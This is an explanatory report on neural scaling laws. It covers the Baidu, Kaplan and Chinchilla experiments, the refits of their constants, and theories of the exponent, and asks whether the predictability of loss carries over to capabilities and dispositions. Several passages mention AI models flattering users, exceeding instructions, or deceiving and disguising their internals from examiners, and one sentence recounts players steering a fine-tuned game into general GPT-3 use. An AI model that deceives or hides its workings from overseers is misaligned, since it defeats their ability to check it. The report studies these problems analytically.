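# Neural scaling laws as evidence that trained networks are predictable

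## What scaling laws are and what people infer from them

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws are for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As developers train larger models on more data, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough that developers can fit it to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

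Few other properties of trained networks are this regular, so some researchers see scaling laws as the start of a science of neural networks that would resemble physics. Others object that researchers could forecast a new model's average error well but still could not predict which abilities it would have or how it would behave. Safety depends on abilities and behaviour, so it matters how far the regularity in average error extends to them.

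### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make that token slightly more probable next time.

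The penalty for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was one. The loss, also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of these penalties over a large body of unseen text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

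No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she opened the", the next word could reasonably be "door", "letter" or "window", so even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. The loss it would still incur is called the irreducible loss.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

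### A power law in numbers

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For the loss L as a function of training compute C, a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is the exponent, which sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Suppose, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that E is 1.5, that α is 0.1, and that a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79.

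| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 10^21 | 0.79 | 2.29 | 9.9 |
| 10^22 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 10^23 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 7.4 |

When both axes are logarithmic, the reducible part of the loss falls on a straight line. Halving it takes a thousand times as much compute, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The table does not show whether the model in the bottom row can write a working computer program.

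The loss follows the curve only if developers increase model size, data and length of training together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the others.

### From pretraining to use

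Scaling laws in this classic form describe only pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. Once in use, the model can also use more or less computation on a given answer, called inference-time compute, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts. Post-training and inference-time compute can both change what a system does without changing its pretraining loss.

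The rest of this report distinguishes a model's capabilities from its dispositions. A capability is something a model can do when prompted or trained to. A disposition is something it tends to do in a given kind of situation, such as flattering its user or exceeding its instructions. A model may be able to write a fraudulent email but almost never do so. Testers look for a capability by trying hard to elicit it, and measure a disposition by counting how often the behaviour occurs when nobody is trying to elicit it.

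Capabilities can stay hidden for a long time. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to tell fantasy stories. Players found that with the right inputs they could use the game to access the whole of GPT-3 and discuss any topic.

### The inference in three steps

The case for predictability that starts from scaling laws usually runs through three claims, which people do not always separate:

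1. The loss is lawful. A simple formula, fitted to small models, holds for much larger ones.
2. The loss fixes capabilities. Once the loss of a model is known, so is what it can do, at least roughly.
3. Dispositions are lawful in the same way. How a model tends to behave also varies smoothly with size, data and training, so that measurements on today's models carry over to tomorrow's.

Good evidence for the first claim, about loss, does not by itself support the other two, about capabilities and dispositions. The loss is an average over very varied text, and averages are often smooth even when their components are not. A capability depends on a narrow part of that text. A disposition may concern situations that rarely occur in the training text, and it is often shaped deliberately by post-training, whose effects the pretraining curve does not include.

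Mistakes at the second step can go in either direction. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, which uses GPT-3 as its reference point, describes what it calls the enthusiast's argument for expecting artificial general intelligence from such models. The argument starts from the premise that the loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. The essay predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it. The models of the following years did far more than that. Seeing the loss fall as predicted would not have corrected the essay's forecast, because the dispute was about what a lower loss would bring.

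### What would make a regularity physics-like

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for a physics of neural networks. The fourteen researchers believe that such a theory is already emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics, because gradients move a network through the space of its possible parameter settings during training, much as forces move a body through physical space. They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean explicit about where it stops working. Their evidence includes what they call simple empirical laws. They count neural scaling laws among these and compare them to physical laws such as those of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm.

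Kepler's third law and Boyle's law are also power laws, so the comparison is worth taking literally. A planet's orbital period grows as its distance from the sun to the power 3/2, and the pressure of a gas at constant temperature varies as its volume to the power −1. Such laws differ from an ordinary trend line in five ways: they are precise, hold over a wide range, do not depend on the details of the system, can be derived from principles, and have known limits of validity.

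Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations of the loss from a straight line across dozens of data points. The data cover several orders of magnitude, whereas Kepler had six planets whose distances from the sun span a factor of about 25.

Indifference to detail means that most facts about a system make no difference to the law. Kepler's law, for example, holds whatever a planet is made of. Training a network involves many choices, but Simon and colleagues stress that within a family of network designs, the final loss follows from just three numbers: compute, data and network size. Researchers have found similar curves for images, video and mathematics. Some details do still matter, because the value of the exponent seems to come largely from structure in the data and may also depend on the network's design and training algorithm.

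Newton derived Kepler's laws from gravitation, and physicists later derived Boyle's law from the motion of molecules. There are several candidate explanations for how a network's loss scales, but no theory can reliably predict the exponent from the data and the network across realistic settings. The measured exponents also do not look like the simple fractions that an elementary argument about dimensions would give. Simon and colleagues list explaining the exponents among the open problems of their field, and regard calculating them as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. They also note that many physical laws began as unexplained regularities.

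When a law is derived from a theory, the theory also helps show where the law fails. Physicists know that Boyle's law fails for a gas close to condensing, and they know why. Researchers know that the loss curve must flatten as it nears the irreducible loss, but Ganguli and colleagues point out that this loss is hard to estimate beforehand. Without a theory of why the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, researchers have no principled way to tell where it will stop being one.

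So the scaling law for the loss is roughly where Kepler's laws were before Newton, a well-supported regularity that no deeper theory yet explains. It is weaker evidence that other quantities are predictable. Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of a network obey no simple general law, or do not appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. Researchers have found such a law for the loss, but they would have to study separately whether a tendency to deceive also follows one.

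### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues do not claim that learning mechanics supports the whole three-step inference. They distinguish three levels at which one can study a network, and compare them to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal features and circuits that produce a network's behaviour, is the biology, and it connects the other two levels. The psychology is the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They place this level farthest from the physics, so their theory is least equipped to explain capabilities and dispositions.

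The researchers chose this arrangement because functions that carry meaning for people are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns "dog" or "cat", which is why people train networks to do it. Concepts like "flattery" and "exceeding instructions" are hard to formalize in the same way. Simon and colleagues hope to contribute to safety indirectly, by giving firmer foundations to interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative.

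Simon compared the relation between the levels to the one between physics and the brain in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his work. He said that explaining thought from quantum physics alone is very difficult, but explaining why neurons fire without any atomic physics is impossible. He added that there is no dogmatic reason why deep learning should have a physics any more than a pharmacology, but people who asked certain natural questions kept arriving at physics-like problems.

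The same interview explains when small experiments are informative about large systems. Engineers cannot build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times, so they test a small model. But strength does not increase in proportion to size, which is why an ant can carry many times its own weight and a person cannot. A small bridge is informative about a large one only if the engineer knows which quantities to hold fixed between them. Theorists have worked this out for some of the settings of a training run. A method called μTransfer lets developers tune the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) on a small network and use it on a much wider one, where it remains close to the best choice. This is a theoretical and practical success, but it concerns how to train a network well. It is still an open question whether comparable quantities exist for a tendency to flatter or to deceive.

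### Predictable averages and surprising particulars

Ganguli and colleagues argued early on that large generative models have a highly predictable loss, but that no one can predict their specific capabilities, inputs and outputs ahead of time. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, had both worked on the best-known measurements of the loss two years before, so they had good reason to take scaling laws seriously.

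Their clearest example is arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Guessing yields 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. All versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

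These figures show that the loss curve contained no obvious sign that the abilities would appear. They are weaker evidence that the abilities appeared suddenly, because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and performance could have risen in almost any way between those sizes.

Ganguli and colleagues use the weather to explain how the two patterns can coexist. A single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average because individual data points vary much more than the average does. Likewise, any one task is a tiny part of what a model might be asked to produce, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. Lower loss still tends to go with better scores on many tasks, on average and loosely. That is enough for investors, because a company can calculate what a given loss will cost and expect a generally more useful product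 in return. Ganguli and colleagues therefore argue that predictability speeds up the building of models whose particular effects remain hard to foresee. In a memo on the paper, Anthropic said that developers cannot tell anyone precisely which new behaviours will emerge as they scale up.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) describes a similar limit. If a task requires several steps and every one must succeed, the chance of overall success rises much more sharply than the chance of success at each step. Someone who knew the steps could still make a forecast, but for many real tasks nobody knows them, especially before any model has solved the task. So even with an exact prediction of a model's loss, we may not be able to tell which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

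### How much the gap matters

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, was among the earliest and most insistent advocates of scaling. In his essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, he argues that neural networks will become ever more intelligent as growing computing resources let researchers run them at the necessary scale. He also sharply criticizes forecasting from the loss. In 2021 he objected that someone who extrapolates the loss can extend the curve but cannot say at what loss a model will be able to break into computers, when it will learn new tasks from a few examples, which ability will come next, or how much money the next small improvement will earn. He thinks the overall curve is smooth because it combines hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, whose abrupt jumps average out.

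Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, conceded that smooth trend lines may well underlie every important event, and that someone who had watched the same development on several other planets could use them to predict when each event would happen. But he argued that because we have only one planet to observe, nobody knows where on the lines the events fall.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects progress to be fairly gradual, replied that he was happy to forecast revenue and benchmark scores from trends, and that critics who found those measures unsuitable should propose others. He has a point, because no one can test for a jump that hasn't been defined in advance. Others on his side pointed to a Google chatbot. Human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as its perplexity fell. This is evidence that the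 loss can track something people care about, though general conversational quality is closer to an average than the ability to break into a computer is. Branwen asked for thresholds on particular abilities, and those who replied mostly offered trends in broad measures, so both sides could be right about what they describe.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a position between them. He accepts that new abilities can break existing trends but argues that empirical findings still generalise surprisingly far. One of his examples is adversarial inputs, which are images or text altered slightly to make a network err. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as he knew, every neural network since has been vulnerable to them, despite large changes in how people build and train networks. Another is that models pretrained on more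 and better data need fewer examples to learn a new task. This pattern was visible from about 2016 and eventually led to models that learn from a handful of examples. He also cites the phage group, who studied viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. Colleagues had advised them against studying these viruses, which they thought too simple to be instructive, but much of what the group learned turned out to hold for humans.

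Steinhardt warns against relying on the prestige of physics to justify these inferences. Physical laws have fundamental symmetries, such as holding at every place and time, and there is no reason to expect similar symmetries in machine learning. A finding generalises because of some underlying mechanism, which is often obvious only in hindsight. One reader objected that the phage group already knew a good deal about the larger organisms they hoped to understand, whereas an alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

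Steinhardt's claims are also looser than a scaling law. "Networks remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs" includes no exponent or date, but it can be more useful for safety than a precise forecast of the loss because it identifies a weakness engineers should plan for. He is fairly hopeful about dispositions. He predicts that networks in unfamiliar situations will show one of a small range of plausible behaviours, so modest evidence about what people want would help a lot, though he does not claim to have shown this. He also says measurement would stop working on a system that was much more intelligent than its examiners and deliberately disguised what goes on inside it. He proposes steering training well away from producing such a system, which would require developers to notice the disposition while they can still measure it.

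## Training experiments that measure the loss

The claim that the loss follows a law is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure the loss of each, and look for a formula that fits. The best-known of these experiments come from Baidu in 2017, OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022.

### Error against the amount of data

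Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how fast networks improve as they get more training examples. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they cut a large dataset into portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before, over two or three orders of magnitude, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The project used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

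In every field the error of the best model fell as a power law in the number of training examples m:

error(m) = k × m^(−β)

The exponent β varied widely between tasks. The right-hand column below is calculated from the exponents and ignores the irreducible error, the level at which the curve must eventually flatten.

| Task | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
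| Language modelling, by character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9 times |

Earlier theory had mostly suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, so the measured ones came as a surprise.

Changing the network moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. Language models with two quite different designs had almost the same exponent. A different training algorithm lowered the curve for character models by about 5% without making it noticeably steeper. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent within a task.

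The power law holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. With enough data, a model of fixed size runs out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The team expected the loss to level off eventually at the irreducible error, but saw this only on toy problems.

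The largest runs also tended to drift above the line. When this happened with the language models, Hestness and colleagues responded by searching harder for good training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is a sensible way to debug a network, but it means the researchers used the power law to judge the same training runs that served as evidence for it.

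### Model size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, focused on language and covered a much wider range. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without it.

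They fitted a separate formula for each ingredient, for cases where the other two were plentiful:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. C is the compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each), assuming the developer picks the best model size and batch size for each budget. The formulas held over about six orders of magnitude in N, two in D and eight in C. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The large constants depend on the method of splitting text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

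None of these formulas includes a term for irreducible loss. The team knew the loss could not fall to zero, but they left the term out because they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that, as compute (C) grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because the loss has a larger exponent for data than for model size. But larger models also learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it is most efficient to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

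Developers took the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

### Chinchilla and the best split of a budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The most direct of their several methods for estimating the best model size was to fix a compute budget and train models of different sizes, each with that budget. A small model has too little capacity, and a large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. They did this for nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and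 tracked how the best size changed.

They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the additional loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the additional loss from imperfect training, since the model is trained on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. Both additional losses shrink as power laws, and the formula assumes that they add up. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

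To find the best split, recall that training compute is about 6 × N × D. Once the budget C is fixed, choosing N also settles D. Making the model slightly larger reduces the second term and, because less text is affordable, increases the third. At the best size the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best D as C^b, with b = α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a as 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 using three different methods. So ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

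Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75. The researchers warn that Chinchilla's training text, four times as much as Gopher's, may have included some of the test passages. Even so, the model they had picked by extrapolation was clearly better, at a compute budget about 190 times the largest in their valley experiment. Because of the cost, they had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

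### One loss from two sets of constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, later checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a published chart by reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

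The table compares the two sets of constants for the Chinchilla model, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12. For the Hoffmann constants, it uses the more exact values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in that paper's source files. With these values, the model term is 406.4/N^0.3392, or 406.4/4,772.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
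| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Model term A/N^α | 0.0852 | 0.0815 |
| Data term B/D^β | 0.1423 | 0.0752 |
| **Total loss** | **1.9209** | **1.9739** |

(With the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the total is 1.937.)

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the components differ much more. The new data term is about half the old one, and a higher irreducible loss, E, makes up most of the difference. A lower E with a larger data term gives almost the same loss as a higher E with a smaller data term, at least over the measured range.

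The gap between the two fits grows with scale. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data, the old constants give a loss of about 1.75 and the new ones about 1.85, so the gap is nearly twice what it is for Chinchilla. The reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, which is how much it could still improve, is 0.23 with the old constants and 0.16 with the new.

The new constants also change the advice on how to split a compute budget. With them, the two sides of the balance condition are both 0.028, so Chinchilla is almost exactly at the optimum. With the old constants, the sides are 0.029 and 0.041, so a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla and their other methods supported that choice.

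The cause was that the DeepMind team averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. This also made their confidence interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

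A statistical test on the recovered points strongly favours the new constants, but the old fit no longer looks much worse on a plot of the residuals when its unrounded values are used. Even the better fit estimates B imprecisely, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. So a formula can reproduce the loss to within a few percent while its individual constants remain uncertain, including the irreducible loss, the one people most want to know.

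### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

If compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for the best model size implies a model about 155 times larger, while Hoffmann's of about 0.5 implies one about 32 times larger.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used experiments to trace the cause of the disagreement. In more than 900 runs, they trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up, then corrected it in stages, measuring the exponent *a* each time.

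| Set-up | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning rate decays over the actual length of the run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights.

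The largest change came from counting the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues had left this computation out. It makes up only about 10% of the total in the experiment's larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out distorted the trend with size.

The next problem was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models would have reached their most compute-efficient point before the warmup ended, so they had to train on more text than they should have. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with the compute budget, while the best model size seemed to grow quickly.

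Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different part of the schedule, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training, but Porian and colleagues found that correcting it made little difference to a. They closed the remaining gap by choosing the batch size, the learning rate and one further setting of the training algorithm separately for each model size. They then reproduced Hoffmann's exponent while keeping the learning rate constant after warmup, and the model size they predicted for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's own. Lowering the learning rate still gave a better loss, but it had little effect on how to divide a budget.

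Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same explanation by starting from Hoffmann's formula. They used it to generate artificial training results for models as small as Kaplan's, and left the embedding parameters out of the count, as Kaplan had. A power law fitted to these results had an exponent close to 0.73. So Kaplan and colleagues could have found their exponent even if Hoffmann's formula were exactly right.

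Porian and colleagues' results show that a smooth loss curve can hide errors. Their first and last set-ups produced nearly the same curve of loss against compute, but the advice derived from the first was badly off. In that set-up, poor settings made the small models' loss too high, while omitting the last layer from the count made their compute look too low, and the two errors happened to offset each other.

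Tuning also affects whether the loss can be extrapolated. A power law with an irreducible term fitted the best losses from the tuned experiments and extrapolated well, but the same kind of fit extrapolated poorly from the untuned ones. To check the tuned fit, Porian and colleagues trained one larger model, and its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings, much as Hestness and colleagues had assumed when they debugged their networks. So the law describes well-tuned networks, and a failed forecast may be due to bad settings as easily as to a bad formula.

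### Data quality, repetition and rival formulas

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their valley experiment on another collection of web text, where the exponent a was 0.50, and on computer code, where it was 0.53. Both values are close to the original result. They concluded that the advice does not depend on the dataset as long as the model sees each text only once.

The effect of data quality is less settled. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text, which would mean that good text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the text more than once, because the collection is fairly small for the compute DeepSeek used.

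Repetition matters more as developers run short of new text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study extending Hoffmann's law found that up to about four passes over the same data were almost as good as training on new data, that further passes helped noticeably until about the sixteenth, and that the benefit ended at around forty. In the simplest law of this type, each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.75, endless repetition is worth four times the original amount of text, so the loss levels off at the value expected for that much new text.

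Recent experiments contradict the levelling off. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss began to rise when a set of texts was repeated too often, both in fine-tuning and in ordinary pretraining. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), researchers fitted Hoffmann's formula to runs that used each text once, then applied it to runs with repetition as if every token were new. The formula's error grew as a power of the number of repetitions, with an exponent above 1, so doubling the repetitions more than doubled the error. The paper proposes a formula in which repeated text still lowers the data term but adds a growing penalty for overfitting, which is when the model learns particular texts at the expense of what they share with others. When nothing is repeated, the new formula reduces to Hoffmann's.

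Even without repetition, Hoffmann's formula may not be the best one. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival that keeps two separate exponents but links model size and data as Kaplan's combined formula did. On one large set of training runs, both formulas fitted closely, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit). In extrapolations to larger models, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the rival's error, though the two were nearly level at the greatest distance. When the researchers fitted both formulas to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the error of Hoffmann's formula at that distance was about six times the rival's. A close fit to the data was therefore a poor guide to which formula would extrapolate better.

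The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the advice under deliberate perturbations and reported that it was robust. But the advice only covers how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers now train smaller models for longer than is optimal by this measure, because small models are cheaper to run once people are using them.

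### Precision, range and indifference to detail

These measurements are very precise by the standards of machine learning. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss changes by about 0.02 when someone repeats a run with different random starting values, so there is little noise to hide a trend. The exponents are much less certain. The estimate of the exponent β for Hoffmann's data moved from 0.28 to 0.37 when other people analysed the same experiments.

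The simplest scaling law, a straight line on log-log axes, does not hold across all eight orders of magnitude in compute, though that is a wide range for any empirical law. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line of best losses curves slightly. They got different predictions when they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points, and the curvature suggested that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets. An irreducible term in the loss accounts for some of the curvature.

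Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws must fail somewhere. Under their recommended split, data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below what that much data could support. They put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla used about two-thirds of that compute two years later, but by then Hoffmann and colleagues had replaced the split. Kaplan and colleagues also guessed that the loss at the crossing, about 1.7, might be the irreducible loss of natural language. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69, but the teams used different texts and divided them into tokens differently, so the agreement means little.

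Some details have little effect on the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide network of 6 layers with a narrower one of 48 layers and found losses within 3% of each other. As their models' loss fell on the web text they were trained on, it also fell on books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant gap. Larger design changes do matter. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later tokens, where there is more context. For a still simpler design, the multilayer perceptron, Porian and colleagues cite an exponent a of 0.35, which means that data should grow much faster than model size.

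Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to most details of the molecules. Unlike a gas, a network follows its law only if engineers find good settings at each size. Forecasts are most reliable when a developer keeps the architecture and the source of text the same, avoids repeating the text heavily, and tunes every model in the series. A developer who changes one of these things can usually expect another smooth curve, but has to train new models to locate it.

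## Theories of why the loss follows a power law

A developer with a theory of the loss could calculate where a new curve will lie instead of training models to find it. The theory would have to explain why the curve is a power law and what sets its exponent. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2020, which differ on what a large network has that a small one lacks.

Many of the explanations use the same arithmetic. Suppose a network has a long list of things to learn and learns them in order, and learning the k-th lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(1+α). After it has learned the first n, the remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from the rest of the list. This sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss also follows a power law, with an exponent smaller by one.

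### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, base their explanation on the geometry of the data. A photograph may have millions of pixel values, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. The number of independent directions on this surface is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small cells and fits a simple function in each.

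If the cells have side s, covering a d-dimensional cube of side 1 takes s^−d of them. With a fixed number of parameters per cell, s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A network that gave a constant answer within each cell would make errors proportional to s, so its squared error would fall as N^(−2/d). Many networks do better because they compute functions made of straight pieces. A straight piece can match the slope of a smooth target as well as its value, which leaves an error proportional to s² and a squared error proportional to s⁴:

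L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The cross-entropy loss behaves in the same way, because close to the best possible prediction it also grows as the square of the error.

The exponent of about 0.5 that researchers have observed for image classification would correspond to 8 dimensions, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for language to about 53.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary both d and the exponent. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the student's last hidden layer, and the results agreed with the formula. Sharma and Kaplan also tested the formula on image classifiers. For GPT-type language models they could give only a lower bound on d, because the estimates become very uncertain when d is large. Measuring d requires a trained network, so the method doesn't forecast the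 exponent from raw data.

For language, the implied dimension depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan's implies 53. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a term for irreducible loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving out this term nearly halves the exponent for another family of language models. They also object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold.

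### Scarce and plentiful resources

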